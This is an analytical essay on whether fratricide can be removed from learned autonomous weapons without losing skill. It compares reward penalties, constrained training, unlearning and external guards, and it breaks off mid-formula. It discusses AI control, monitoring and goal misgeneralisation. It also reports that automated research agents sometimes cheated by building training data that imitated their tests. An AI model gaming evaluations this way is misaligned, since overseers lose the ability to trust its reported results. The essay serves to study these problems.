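# Capability and controllability in learned autonomous weapons: can they be separated?

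## Learned weapons and what it would mean to separate skill from fault

Once launched, an autonomous weapon finds and attacks a target without any further human decision. Such weapons predate modern machine learning. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can detect and attack radar emitters whose locations were unknown at launch, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*.

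An engineer who programs a weapon writes the rule that leads from a sensor reading to an action, and a colleague can read and challenge that rule. In newer, learned weapons, a neural network determines at least part of how sensor readings lead to actions. The network is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs match a set of examples or score well in a simulator. A network that turns what the system senses into what it does is called a learned policy. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, an investigation for The New York Times, explains that by finding its own patterns in data, a system can cope with situations nobody anticipated, but that for the same reason nobody can fully predict what it might do.

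A network may learn unwanted behaviour in training. For an armed force, the worst is probably fratricide, an attack on its own or allied people or equipment. Engineers would like to remove or block that behaviour while keeping the network's ability to fly, search and aim. People disagree about whether they can do this by changing the network, by controlling it from outside, or whether neither method works yet.

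### What the machine learns, and from what

Engineers usually train a weapon's perception on labelled images. People draw a box around each vehicle in thousands of pictures and write down what it is, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights until its boxes and names agree with theirs. The result, called a detector, takes in a camera frame and outputs a list of boxes, each with a category and a score. Engineers choose the score below which the rest of the system ignores a box. A detector can only assign the categories in its labels, and when both sides drive the same model of tank, it is much harder to label a photograph "our tank" than "tank".

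The scores also depend on where the images came from. Scaleout Systems, a Swedish start-up that supplies detectors for drones, can adapt a model from desert to city within a day using fresh sensor data, according to 24tv.ua's Ukrainian news report *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами*. The drawback is that the drone then flies with a different network from the one that was tested.

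A network can learn movement from demonstrations. A pilot flies, the system records the sensor readings and the pilot's control inputs, and training pushes the network to reproduce those inputs. A network can also learn movement from reward, usually in simulation, where a crash does no damage. The network tries actions, a scoring function that engineers wrote returns a number after each step, and training makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning and call the expected total score over a mission the return.

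Many drones don't need learned flight control. *Navy Demonstrates AI Autonomy on BQM-177A Target* (Naval Aviation News, 2025) describes an August 2025 test at a California range, where the US Navy and the company Shield AI flew two BQM-177A target drones with a software layer that translates mission commands into flight-control inputs. Such a layer can be conventional code or a neural network, and the software above it works the same way either way.

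The decision part covers whether to attack, which object to attack, and when. People can write it as a priority list. A system can also learn it from reward, and then it develops tactics that nobody wrote. In simulated StarCraft battles, a common test bed for teams of learning agents, allied units learn to concentrate fire on a single enemy. In *When Cooperation Must Change*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give this as an example of a habit an operator might later want a team to drop.

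In a modular system, separate components pass each other quantities that a person can read, such as a category, a score or a coordinate. One of Scaleout's test drones ran a small detector called YOLOv8 Nano on an Nvidia board that hobbyists can buy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. A drone of this sort can estimate range without a depth sensor by using the pinhole camera formula, in which distance equals focal length times the object's real height, divided by its height in the image. The formula isn't learned, but an error by the learned detector can still make its result wrong. If the detector mistakes a truck 2 metres high for a type that is 3 metres high, the estimated distance is 50% too long. An engineer with the logs can at least find the step that went wrong.

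An end-to-end system has no such steps. One network turns camera images into control signals, and training adjusts all of it at once. The network can exploit cues that no engineer would have thought to list, but it has no intermediate value marked "friendly" that a person could inspect or attach a rule to. Stopping such a drone from attacking a friendly truck requires retraining it or building a separate device that recognises friendly trucks.

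### Three systems from 2026

ALMA is a BAE Systems Bofors programme for a cheap loitering munition, a drone that spends most of its mission searching an area before it strikes. Scaleout supplied the onboard software. On a snow-covered Swedish range in January 2026, the drone detected several objects, worked out their coordinates, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. According to Tom's Hardware, the whole mission took under 320 seconds, including about 200 seconds of reconnaissance.

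A learned network did the detecting and identifying. According to another Ukrainian report, РБК-Україна's *Дрони НАТО обійдуть РЕБ*, the ranking also ran on board but followed priorities that people had set beforehand. People also set the mission's limits, started it and kept a pilot in reserve. The drone did not use its link during the demonstration, but TechRadar adds that the link stayed up throughout, so the drone was not tested without one. BAE left the strike out of its own release about the event.

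Scout AI, an American start-up, used learned models for more of the work. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes a closed test in central California. After the company's system received a command phrase, a model with more than 100 billion parameters drew up a plan. It passed parts of the plan to models of around 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on the drones, which issued commands to the driving and flight software. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, and one of them blew up an unarmed truck.

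Learned models did the planning and perception, and apparently some of the flight control, while people supplied the command and the truck. Collin Otis, the company's technology chief, says the software operates under defined rules of engagement. People would have fixed those too, though Jacobs gives no detail on how this works. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the US has to pursue this kind of work to stay competitive, and he also points out that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably.

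Ukraine says Russia has been testing its version on the city of Zaporizhzhia. On July 6, 2026, a small Molniya drone flew towards a gas station there, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. Kramer reports, from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team, that operators had programmed the gas station as the destination and left the drone to pick the exact object, most likely propane tanks. Because the onboard computer was unencrypted, investigators could examine the terrain images that kept the drone on course and find in its code which kinds of object its makers had trained it to recognise. People had set the destination, the stored terrain images and the types of target, while a trained network recognised objects and made the final choice. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific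 objects".

The evidence for full autonomy is circumstantial but fairly good. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, lists the main grounds: the drones carried cameras and minicomputers but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. However, the findings come from one side in the war, and the two computers that reporters photographed came from drones other than the one that killed. That drone flew into a wall near a civilian target that people had chosen. Nothing published suggests that its software mistook civilians for combatants, the failure that opponents of these weapons warn about.

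### One drone, 100 vehicles, and three ways to hit one's own side

None of these accounts mentions a friendly vehicle near the target, so examining fratricide requires a hypothetical case. Suppose a drone searches an area containing 100 vehicles, some hostile and some friendly. The proportion varies by mission and is not given to the drone. The drone is allowed to attack vehicles it judges hostile. It carries a detector, the last reported positions of friendly units, and a policy for searching and attacking that its makers trained in simulation.

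The drone may misclassify a friendly vehicle as an enemy, perhaps because both armies drive the same truck, mud covers the markings, or the training pictures showed friendly vehicles only from the side. The objective may not be at fault in such a case, since even a policy that put an enormous value on sparing friendly vehicles would fire if it misclassified one as an enemy.

Or the drone may recognise the vehicle well enough, but have an objective that gives no weight, or too little, to sparing it. A Ukrainian test near Bakhmut is a simple example. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a manufacturer confirmed that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. The reported instructions made no exceptions, so if Ukrainian soldiers were safe, it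 was because of where people had sent the drones.

A penalty in the scoring function can reduce attacks on friendly vehicles, but it doesn't rule them out. Suppose training gives 1 point for destroying a hostile vehicle and takes away c points for destroying a friendly one. If, given the sensor data, the vehicle in view has a probability p of being friendly, an attack scores (1 − p) − cp on average, which is positive when p is below 1/(1 + c). With no penalty, the drone gains by attacking anything that has some chance of being hostile. With c = 9, it gains by attacking anything less than 10 per cent likely to be friendly, and with c = 99, anything less than 1 per cent likely.

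Training can also give a network an objective that no one specified. If every hostile vehicle in the simulator moved and every friendly one stood still, a network that learned to attack whatever moves would score perfectly in the simulator but would attack a friendly column on the move. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a network keeps its skills in a new setting but does not pursue the intended goal.

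The remaining route is a communications failure. For example, a friendly platoon drives into the area after launch and its commander reports the new position or orders a recall, but the message never reaches the drone. The drone's detector and objective may both be sound, but it still attacks because its information is twenty minutes old. Designing a weapon to survive jamming tends to make this worse, since a drone that can finish its mission without a link can also finish it after someone has tried to call it off. If the Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas, no message could have reached them.

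### Separation as two conditions

Wu and colleagues work on simulated cooperative games, but their definition applies to weapons with little change. They begin by describing the forbidden behaviour as a formula over events in a mission. For the drone, the formula would be true if the drone attacks a friendly vehicle at any moment. It covers every friendly vehicle, so a drone that learned to spare only one particular truck would still meet the condition by attacking another. The formula also covers all three routes, because it describes what happened without specifying the cause.

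Write π₀ for the original policy and π⁻ for the changed one. J(π) is the return of a policy. R(π; c) is the probability that the policy shows the forbidden behaviour in a context c, where a context might be a type of terrain, a mix of vehicles or an opponent who is trying to provoke the fault. R*(π) is the highest value that R(π; c) reaches over a stated set of contexts. Skill and fault are then separate when both of these hold:

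R*(π⁻) ≤ ε

J(π⁻) ≥ J(π₀) − δ

Here ε is the limit on risk and δ is the performance that the user is willing to give up. Suppose the original drone destroys 40 hostile vehicles on an average mission, with δ = 4 and ε = 0.001. The changed drone must still destroy at least 36 on average, and it may attack a friendly vehicle in at most one mission in a thousand, even in the worst of the stated contexts. Each condition is trivial without the other, because a drone that never fires meets the limit on risk and the original drone meets the limit on lost performance.

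Measuring risk in the worst context makes a large difference. Suppose the drone has a 1 per cent chance of attacking each friendly vehicle, independently of the others. If 10 of the 100 vehicles are friendly, the chance of at least one such attack is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. If 90 are friendly, the chance for the same drone is about 60 per cent. To reach ε = 0.001 with 90 friendly vehicles, the error rate per friendly vehicle would have to fall to roughly 1 in 90,000. Real errors will not be independent, since a paint scheme that causes one misidentification will probably cause the same error on every vehicle painted that way. At the same error rate per vehicle, this means fewer missions with friendly losses but more losses in each, and R reflects only how often such missions occur.

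Two details need care in moving from games to weapons, and the second is harder to fix. First, Wu and colleagues measure the retained return in contexts that are unrelated to the forbidden behaviour or that the user has asked to preserve. A drone that became useless whenever friendly vehicles were nearby could still pass, so for a weapon the return should also include mixed missions. Second, "friendly" in the formula means actually friendly, regardless of what the detector returned. Software can read this from the state of a simulated world, but in the field nobody has a complete and current list of friendly vehicles, and if such a list existed, operators would give it to the drone.

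One of their experiments shows why the return belongs in the definition. In a two-dimensional robot simulator, agents had learned to get through a narrow passage by having one yield or block while another went through, and the researchers declared this habit forbidden. In the worst context tested, the original team showed it with a probability of 0.755. A filter that intercepted the forbidden actions at run time reduced this to 0.341, but the return fell from 47.5 to 29.6 because the network kept outputting the same actions and the agents got stuck near the passage. An edited network reached 0.340 with a return of 158.2, so only the filter fails a reasonable δ. Both fail any ε below about a third, and a limit that high would be absurd for fratricide. The edited network's return, more than three times the original, suggests that the starting policy was far from its best, so some of the gain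 may have come from further training and not from losing the habit.

### Inside the network and outside it

American policy has a term for each of the two places to intervene. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary. The memorandum requires both properties of all AI that national security agencies adopt. It also orders an update of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons.

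Steerability corresponds to turning π₀ into π⁻ by changing the weights, either through a different training objective or through unlearning, which edits a trained network to remove a chosen behaviour. Controllability leaves the weights alone and adds an external control, such as a person with a radio link or run-time assurance, a simpler mechanism that overrides the network when it is about to leave a safe region. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* describes a similar approach, in which the machine has permission to operate inside a defined boundary and people keep control of mission-level decisions.

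Wu and colleagues want the changed network to meet both conditions without a detachable guard. That seems stricter than necessary for a weapon, because one can treat the network and its guard together as the policy and ask whether the combination keeps R* under ε without losing more than δ.

Neither American definition contains an ε or a δ, or names a behaviour that the system must not show. A drone could be perfectly steerable towards destroying more vehicles without being any safer for friendly ones. Controllability also means something narrower for a munition than for most software, because an explosion cannot be corrected afterwards. The monitor therefore has to act on a prediction before release. If the drone has no working link, the monitor also has to be on board and rely on the sensors the airframe can carry.

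The three routes to fratricide respond differently to the two kinds of intervention. An objective that undervalues friendly vehicles is a natural case for steering. A misread vehicle is a problem for both, since a guard that relies on the same detector will make the same mistake. For the lost message, engineers could train the drone to hold fire once its position reports are more than, say, ten minutes old, or put the same rule in a timer outside the network. Under heavy jamming, either version would leave many hostile vehicles unattacked, and that loss has to stay within δ.

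## The view that unwanted behaviour can be trained out

People who want to change the network argue that because training produced the unwanted behaviour, more training can alter it. They also object to leaving the network unchanged behind an external filter, because it goes on proposing actions that the filter blocks, as the narrow-passage test by Wu and colleagues showed. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, warn that unsafe behaviour "can resurface once the guardrail is bypassed or removed", and they call removing the behaviour itself "a fundamentally more durable form of behavioral control".

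The approach also has practical advantages for a cheap munition, because an edited network needs no second device or radio link and runs as fast as the original. A run-time filter, by contrast, made each decision 19 to 31 per cent slower in Wu and colleagues' tests.

### Penalties in the score

The simplest method is a penalty in the scoring function. Call it λ, against 1 point for a hostile vehicle and 0 for holding fire. As before, the drone gains by firing only when the chance that the vehicle is friendly is below 1/(1 + λ). The probability q that it is hostile, given everything the sensors show, must therefore satisfy

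q > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 10 this threshold is 0.909, and with λ = 100 it is 0.990.

So λ determines how sure the drone must be, but it doesn't make the drone any better at telling vehicles apart. Suppose that 50 of the 100 vehicles in the search area are hostile, and that the detector can sort them into only three groups:

| Group | Hostile | Friendly | q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probably hostile | 38 | 2 | 0.95 |
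| Unclear | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Probably friendly | 2 | 38 | 0.05 |

With λ = 10 the drone attacks the first group and destroys 38 hostile vehicles and 2 friendly ones, while with λ = 100 it attacks nothing. No value of λ makes it destroy the 38 hostile vehicles and spare the 2 friendly ones, because it can't distinguish between the 40 vehicles. A better camera might split the group into 30 vehicles that are certainly hostile and 10 with q = 0.8, and then the drone could destroy 30 hostile vehicles and no friendly ones at λ = 100.

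Besides moving the threshold, a penalty can train the drone to take a second look if it is able to. Suppose that holding fire is worth V points because the drone can circle and see the vehicle from another side. The threshold then rises to (λ + V)/(1 + λ), which is 0.955 for λ = 10 and V = 0.5. The penalty may also lead an end-to-end network to use details in the image that it had no reason to use before. But if the two armies drive the same truck and the camera can't see anything that distinguishes them, no penalty will help the drone tell them apart.

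Combat training does not always include such a penalty. In a US Army Research Laboratory study, *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements*, Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021) trained eight simulated soldiers to fight eight others in the game StarCraft. The score gave 10 points for each enemy killed and another 200 for killing them all, with no penalty for harm to their own side. Without guidance, agents in this game mostly learned to attack head-on. The researchers split the team into two groups at the start, as Army doctrine prescribes for an attack from the flank, and in one version they also scripted the approach. They report better performance than from reinforcement learning alone. This is decent evidence that engineers can shape combat tactics through training, although adding a manoeuvre is different from removing a fault.

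### Limits on expected harm

Somebody has to choose λ, which amounts to deciding how many destroyed enemy vehicles make up for one friendly crew. In constrained training, engineers instead state a limit d on the harm they will accept, and the training procedure works out the penalty:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the return and C(π) is the expected number of friendly vehicles hit per mission. The usual method combines the two in a Lagrangian, a standard device for optimising under a constraint:

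L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Training then alternates between two steps. The network improves its score while λ stays fixed, exactly as it would under a penalty set by hand. Then the procedure measures the average harm over recent missions, Ĉ, and updates λ, now called the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

Here η is a small step size. The penalty grows when the drone does more harm than the limit allows and shrinks when it does less, but never falls below zero.

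This example uses the same 100 vehicles, with d = 1 and η = 0.1, and assumes that the network adapts fully in every round. At λ = 0 the drone attacks everything and hits 50 friendly vehicles, so λ rises to 4.9. The drone then attacks only the first group and hits 2 friendly vehicles per mission, so λ rises by 0.1 a round. Once λ passes 19, the threshold is above 0.95 and the drone stops firing, so λ falls until the drone fires again. Over many rounds the drone hits an average of 1 friendly vehicle and 19 hostile ones per mission. Training has met the limit, but the drone destroys only half as many hostile vehicles as it would at λ = 10. For any given λ the firing rule is the same as before, so constrained training can't overcome the detector's confusion either.

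The limit also applies to an average. The chance of hitting at least one friendly vehicle can never exceed the expected number hit, so d = 0.001 keeps that chance to at most one in a thousand, averaged over the training missions. But R* is the risk in the worst context. Suppose one training mission in a thousand took place on a kind of terrain where the drone always hit one friendly vehicle, and it hit none anywhere else. The average would meet the limit, but R* would be 1. Engineers can give each context its own limit and multiplier, but only for contexts they have thought of and can simulate.

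### Unlearning in teams of agents

Penalties and limits both require someone to know during training what the system must not do. Wu and colleagues argue for waiting until after training, because when a whole team shares one score, it is hard to withhold credit from one habit without also withholding it from the useful cooperation around it. Their method, CARVE, starts with a trained team and a formula that describes the unwanted habit.

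In the StarCraft test, the unwanted habit was concentrated fire, where two or more units attack the same enemy at the same step. A small program follows each battle and records how much of the pattern has occurred. Two extra networks learn to predict the team's eventual score and the chance that the team will complete the pattern. To find the responsible decisions, the method replaces an agent's action with another that the agent might plausibly have taken and recalculates the predicted risk. It does this for many combinations of agents, since two may produce the habit together when neither would alone.

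The next step is to decide which weights to change. For a direction u in weight space, uᵀGu measures how strongly a step in that direction affects the habit, and uᵀFu measures how much it disturbs the behaviour that should stay. CARVE uses the directions in which uᵀGu is large compared with uᵀFu, and it changed about 13 per cent of the weights on average. Training then moves the agents towards replacement actions with a high predicted score and a low predicted risk, because a team that only stops the habit may have no way to win. Finally, the researchers try to bring the habit back with unfamiliar starting positions, partners and role assignments, and they add any battles in which it returns to the training data for another round.

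Training out unwanted behaviour can also damage unrelated behaviour unless the training objective protects it. When Wu and colleagues left out the part of the objective that does this, retained performance on three robot tasks fell from 0.999 to 0.645, while the amount of unwanted behaviour removed hardly changed.

They also ran the older methods on the same StarCraft team, including MACPO, a more cautious form of constrained training for several agents:

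| Method | Worst-case rate of the habit | Return | Performance retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original team | 0.875 | 8.407 | 1.000 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.750 | 4.163 | 0.673 |
| Lagrangian multiplier | 0.625 | 4.702 | 0.747 |
| MACPO | 0.500 | 4.524 | 0.544 |
| CARVE | 0.500 | 7.268 | 0.941 |

CARVE clearly lost the least skill. The last column compares each team with the original's return in the same run, so it doesn't match the ratio of the returns shown. Calculated from those returns, CARVE's loss is about 14 per cent rather than 6. The worst-case rates are all multiples of one eighth, so they may be based on as few as eight battles per context.

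Across the five test environments, CARVE reduced the average rate of the habit by 91.4 per cent in ordinary contexts and by 83.3 per cent in the worst ones, with a median performance loss of 5.9 per cent. In a cooking game, a warehouse game and a food-gathering game, the fixed penalty, the multiplier and MACPO eliminated the habit, but the resulting teams scored zero. These zero scores may partly reflect how the researchers tuned the methods competing with their own. In a flocking task, the fixed penalty kept 94 per cent of performance and did slightly better than CARVE in unfamiliar contexts.

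CARVE's worst loss, 45.8 per cent, came in the cooking game, where the forbidden habit was dividing the work between cooking and delivering. The amount of skill lost when a habit is removed seems to depend on how much the skill relied on it. A drone doesn't need to hit friendly vehicles in order to hit hostile ones, but it must be ready to fire at the 40 vehicles it cannot tell apart.

These tests differ greatly from real weapon use. The simulator records exactly who attacked whom, there are no cameras, and concentrated fire is a harmless tactic that the researchers chose to forbid. The edited team could still concentrate its fire half the time in the worst context. CARVE's published procedure accepts an edit once the rates have fallen by a chosen amount and enough performance remains. It doesn't require the rates to fall below a fixed ε.

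### Unlearning in robot and language models

Robot models are closer to a weapon in one respect, because they work from camera images. A vision-language-action model takes an image and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) edited two of these models, including OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 demonstrations. In their motivating example, a robot told to pick up a blue cup grasps a red one, which is a similar but much less serious error than attacking the wrong truck. Another of their illustrations involves an instruction that targets a person.

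Ranjan and Polyzou think an error like this can be spread over three parts of the network, which process the image, connect it to the words, and select the action. They sort examples into behaviour to forget, behaviour to keep, and behaviour that is similar to the forbidden kind but must be kept. Training works through the three parts in turn. It increases the error on the first set of examples while keeping the error on the other two steady, and pushes the network's outputs away from its original responses to the forbidden examples.

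On recordings from real robots, the edited OpenVLA showed unsafe or disallowed behaviour in 5 per cent of probes and succeeded at 78 per cent of its tasks. Gradient ascent, which trains the network to get the unwanted examples wrong, produced the same violation rate but a success rate of only 40 per cent. Editing only the image-processing part produced a violation rate of 12 per cent and a success rate of 65 per cent, which supports the idea that the error isn't confined to one part of the network.

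The loss of skill is harder to measure, because the paper's main tables omit the unedited model's success rate, leaving no figure to compare with δ. The nearest substitute is accuracy on the behaviour that was supposed to stay, which dropped by 0.21 for OpenVLA and 0.22 for the second model, pi0fast-base. Those are large losses for an edit meant to be selective. Even on benchmark tasks for robot arms, with no opponent and no long missions, a violation rate of 5 per cent is fifty times the ε of 0.001 in the drone example. The rate rose to 8 per cent when the researchers compressed the edited model to 4-bit numbers, which helps large networks fit on small onboard computers. Ranjan and Polyzou say that their method doesn't guarantee erasure, and they leave open whether it removes the underlying knowledge or mainly suppresses its expression.

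Shi and Wang instead tried to make agents forget whole sequences of actions. Their agents are language models that do household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld or shop on a simulated website. For each of 650 tasks that involve cleaning an object and putting it away, they marked one recorded sequence for the agent to forget.

Shi and Wang build on GRPO, a common training method in which the agent attempts the same task several times and training reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. They add the forbidden sequence to the group and give it a reward just below that of the worst real attempt. They calculate the average from the real attempts alone. Otherwise, if four real attempts all scored 10 and the forbidden sequence scored 9.9, all four would be above average and training would reinforce them merely for beating the forbidden sequence. They also cap the negative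 signal so that it can't overwhelm the rest of training.

After this training, a model with 3 billion parameters reproduced the forbidden sequence exactly in 1.4 per cent of attempts, down from 33.9 per cent. Success on the cleaning tasks fell from 91.5 to 88.4 per cent, and success on other tasks rose slightly. Gradient ascent also removed the sequences, but success fell to 0.9 per cent. In the shopping test, exact repeats fell from 19.4 to 3.9 per cent, and success rose from 68.1 to 76.2 per cent.

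These are the best figures for retained skill in the three unlearning papers, but they describe an easier task. The agent may still clean the object and put it away, as long as it doesn't repeat one series of steps. By that standard, a drone that attacked the same friendly truck from the north instead of the east would count as having forgotten the attack. When a second language model rated how similar the new sequences were to the forbidden ones, the rating fell only from 83.0 to 60.5 per cent. Some of the change in behaviour also came from further training rather than unlearning, since ordinary GRPO with no forbidden sequence in the group alone reduced exact repeats to 23.4 per cent.

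In their results, 595 of the 650 forbidden sequences had completed their task and 55 had failed. Removing the failures raised success on those tasks from zero to 40 per cent. Removing the sequences that worked lowered success from 100 to about 93 per cent, and an average of 9 of them still reappeared exactly. Behaviour that earned a high reward was therefore harder to remove, and removing it lowered performance. A drone trained with too small a penalty would have earned a high reward for attacking doubtful targets, so the same would probably be true of its readiness to fire at them.

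None of the three teams proves that the behaviour is gone. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) does include a proof, but for removing a user's data. After deletion, the learner has exactly the same statistical behaviour as one that had received a neutral placeholder instead of that user's record from the beginning, and deletion takes only a fraction of the computation needed for full retraining. The proof covers problems whose states fit in a table, and part of the bound on performance lost during learning grows with the square of the number of states. A single greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels can take 256^10,000 different values, far too many for a table. Even with a manageable number of states, deleting records wouldn't guarantee that a weapon had lost an unwanted behaviour, because a network could learn to attack friendly trucks from records that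 nobody would think to delete.

### Changing the goal and keeping the skill

Separation would be much easier if a network stored its goal in one place and its skills in another. Engineers could then rewrite the goal and leave everything else alone. In a preliminary experiment, a researcher looked for a separately stored goal in an agent with about 5 million parameters. The agent had been trained for a billion steps in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters.

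The researcher first trained simple classifiers (linear probes) to identify the agent's current goal from activity inside the network. They were accurate, but so were probes that received only the agent's view of the game, because the situation usually made it obvious what to do next. The network's activity therefore added no information about goals beyond what was in the game view. Pushing the activity in the directions the probes had found did not make the agent pursue other goals.

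Changing the weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for killing cows, and moved small sets of weights from the copies into the original. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights, at most 1 per cent of the network, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new task. This is encouraging for the prospect of small, targeted edits.

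The researcher failed to find a general goal setting that could point the agent at any chosen end. The transplanted weights seemed to act as reflexes tied to particular goals, with little sign of long-term planning. If weapons work the same way, engineers couldn't simply replace "attack vehicles" with "attack hostile vehicles". They would first have to train a copy that spared friendly vehicles, which brings back the penalties and limits already described. The experiment also added pursuits to an agent and did not try to remove one. The agent received a symbolic description of its world instead of camera images, so it never had to recognise anything under difficult conditions.

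### Automated searches for a fix

All these methods leave many options open, and human researchers test them slowly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to explore these options. They studied ten faults in language models, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and built on each other's results for up to 48 hours.

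For every fault, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the untrained model in nearly all simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, against 20 per cent for human researchers. This comparison favours the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans had up to eight hours and no chance to revise their ideas.

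The claim about retained capability differs between versions. The paper's abstract says the methods "largely" preserve general capability. The results section of the version on Anthropic's research blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits "largely", and the company's summary describes improvement "without degrading capabilities". The test supports the cautious wording. Chen and his co-authors measured general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected a method only if its 95 per cent confidence interval on one of these lay entirely below the original model's. If a test had 500 questions and the original model got 60 per cent right, a retrained model that got 52 per cent right would pass, because the two intervals would overlap. Passing therefore shows that the researchers did not detect a large loss, which is weaker than showing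 that the loss stays within a chosen δ.

Even this lenient check ruled out a lot. Human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten faults, and for three of those seven, no human idea both passed the check and improved the combined safety score. Experienced people evidently found it difficult to remove a fault while keeping a model's abilities, which makes the agents' results more impressive.

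The models in the main experiments had between 2 and 7 billion parameters and produced text. None of them flew an aircraft or identified vehicles. The closest parallel with weapons is that a simulator can score fratricide automatically, just as a benchmark can score deception. Chen and his co-authors deliberately chose faults that could be scored automatically, so that tests rather than human opinion would decide whether a fix worked. This matters because, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains, optimisation on results that are hard to check tends to leave behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. The agents in these experiments did sometimes cheat, for example by building training data that imitated the tests. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs.

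### Behaviour that nobody has described

Each of these methods starts with a description, whether an entry in a score, a formula, a set of examples or a benchmark. A natural objection is that training can therefore remove only behaviour that someone has thought to describe.

Those who favour training can reasonably reply that a description can be much broader than a list of incidents, as the formula for attacks on friendly vehicles shows. Wu and colleagues' formulas also cover a habit no matter which agents carry it out. Training on a description can also carry over to cases outside it. Chen and colleagues achieved this by using several tests of the same fault at once. For disguised harmful requests, the tests included adding a string of characters to the request, using a role-playing game and rewording the request. When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry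 over.

An armed force that later discovered a new fault could describe it and edit the network again, since Wu and colleagues' edits took between 1/102 and 1/585 of the original training time. Ranjan and Polyzou caution that many successive edits might gradually degrade a robot's skills. An armed force may also discover a weapon's fault only when the weapon destroys a friendly vehicle.

The reply is convincing for variants of a known fault, and armies have long known about fratricide. But the evidence for carry-over comes from new tests of the same named faults. It doesn't show that training against deception, for example, removes a fault nobody had named. Training can also miss a correctly described fault if the simulator never produces the situations that reveal it. If every friendly vehicle in the simulator stands still, the drone that learned to attack whatever moves never hits one,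 so Ĉ is zero, the multiplier stays at zero, and constrained training has nothing to correct. The drone will still attack the first friendly column it finds moving along a road, even though the engineers described fratricide correctly.

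## The view that the agent can be controlled from outside

People who favour external control don't rely on the network being trustworthy, and instead limit what it can do. A guard outside the network might compare each proposed attack with the reported positions of friendly units, and it works the same way whatever the network has learned. Constrained training could not correct the drone that had learned to attack anything that moved, but a guard with a friendly column's current position would block an attack on that column, even if nobody had discovered the fault.

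A guard can also be simple enough for people to check thoroughly. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) calls it "unrealistic to believe that one will ever verify all parts" of an autonomous machine, because the work typically grows exponentially with the system's size. It considers monitoring and run-time assurance more promising.

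Air forces already rely on a guard of this kind to protect pilots. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16s. An automatic system predicts the jet's path over the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the system has saved a number of lives. The system needs data on the terrain and the aircraft's motion, but not on the pilot's reason for diving.

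The guard is also independent of the controller when the controller is learned. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), the guard filters the learner's actions, and engineers can use any learning method. In principle, an armed force could replace a drone's network and keep the same guard.

### Backup controllers, shields and barrier functions

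A 1996 report from Carnegie Mellon University described Simplex, in which a monitor switches from a complicated controller to a simple backup when the system is about to become unsafe. The difficult part is deciding when to switch. An aircraft in a steep dive 10 metres above the ground hasn't crashed yet, but no command can save it. Engineers therefore look for a set of states from which the system can still reach safety, and the monitor switches before the system leaves that set.

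In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) did this for a simulated pendulum that had to stay within one radian, about 57 degrees, of upright. Before each step, the monitor simulated the network's command and then up to 100 steps under the backup controller, which pushed against the lean. If the pendulum passed the limit anywhere in this simulation, the backup controller took over. The drone's backup controller could break off the attack and climb back to a holding circle. In the last moments of a dive the drone can no longer pull out, so the monitor has to decide earlier.

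A shield checks actions against a rule and removes the unsafe ones from the network's choices. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain the idea with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The train may always brake. It may accelerate only if it could do so until the next decision and still stop in time:

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e

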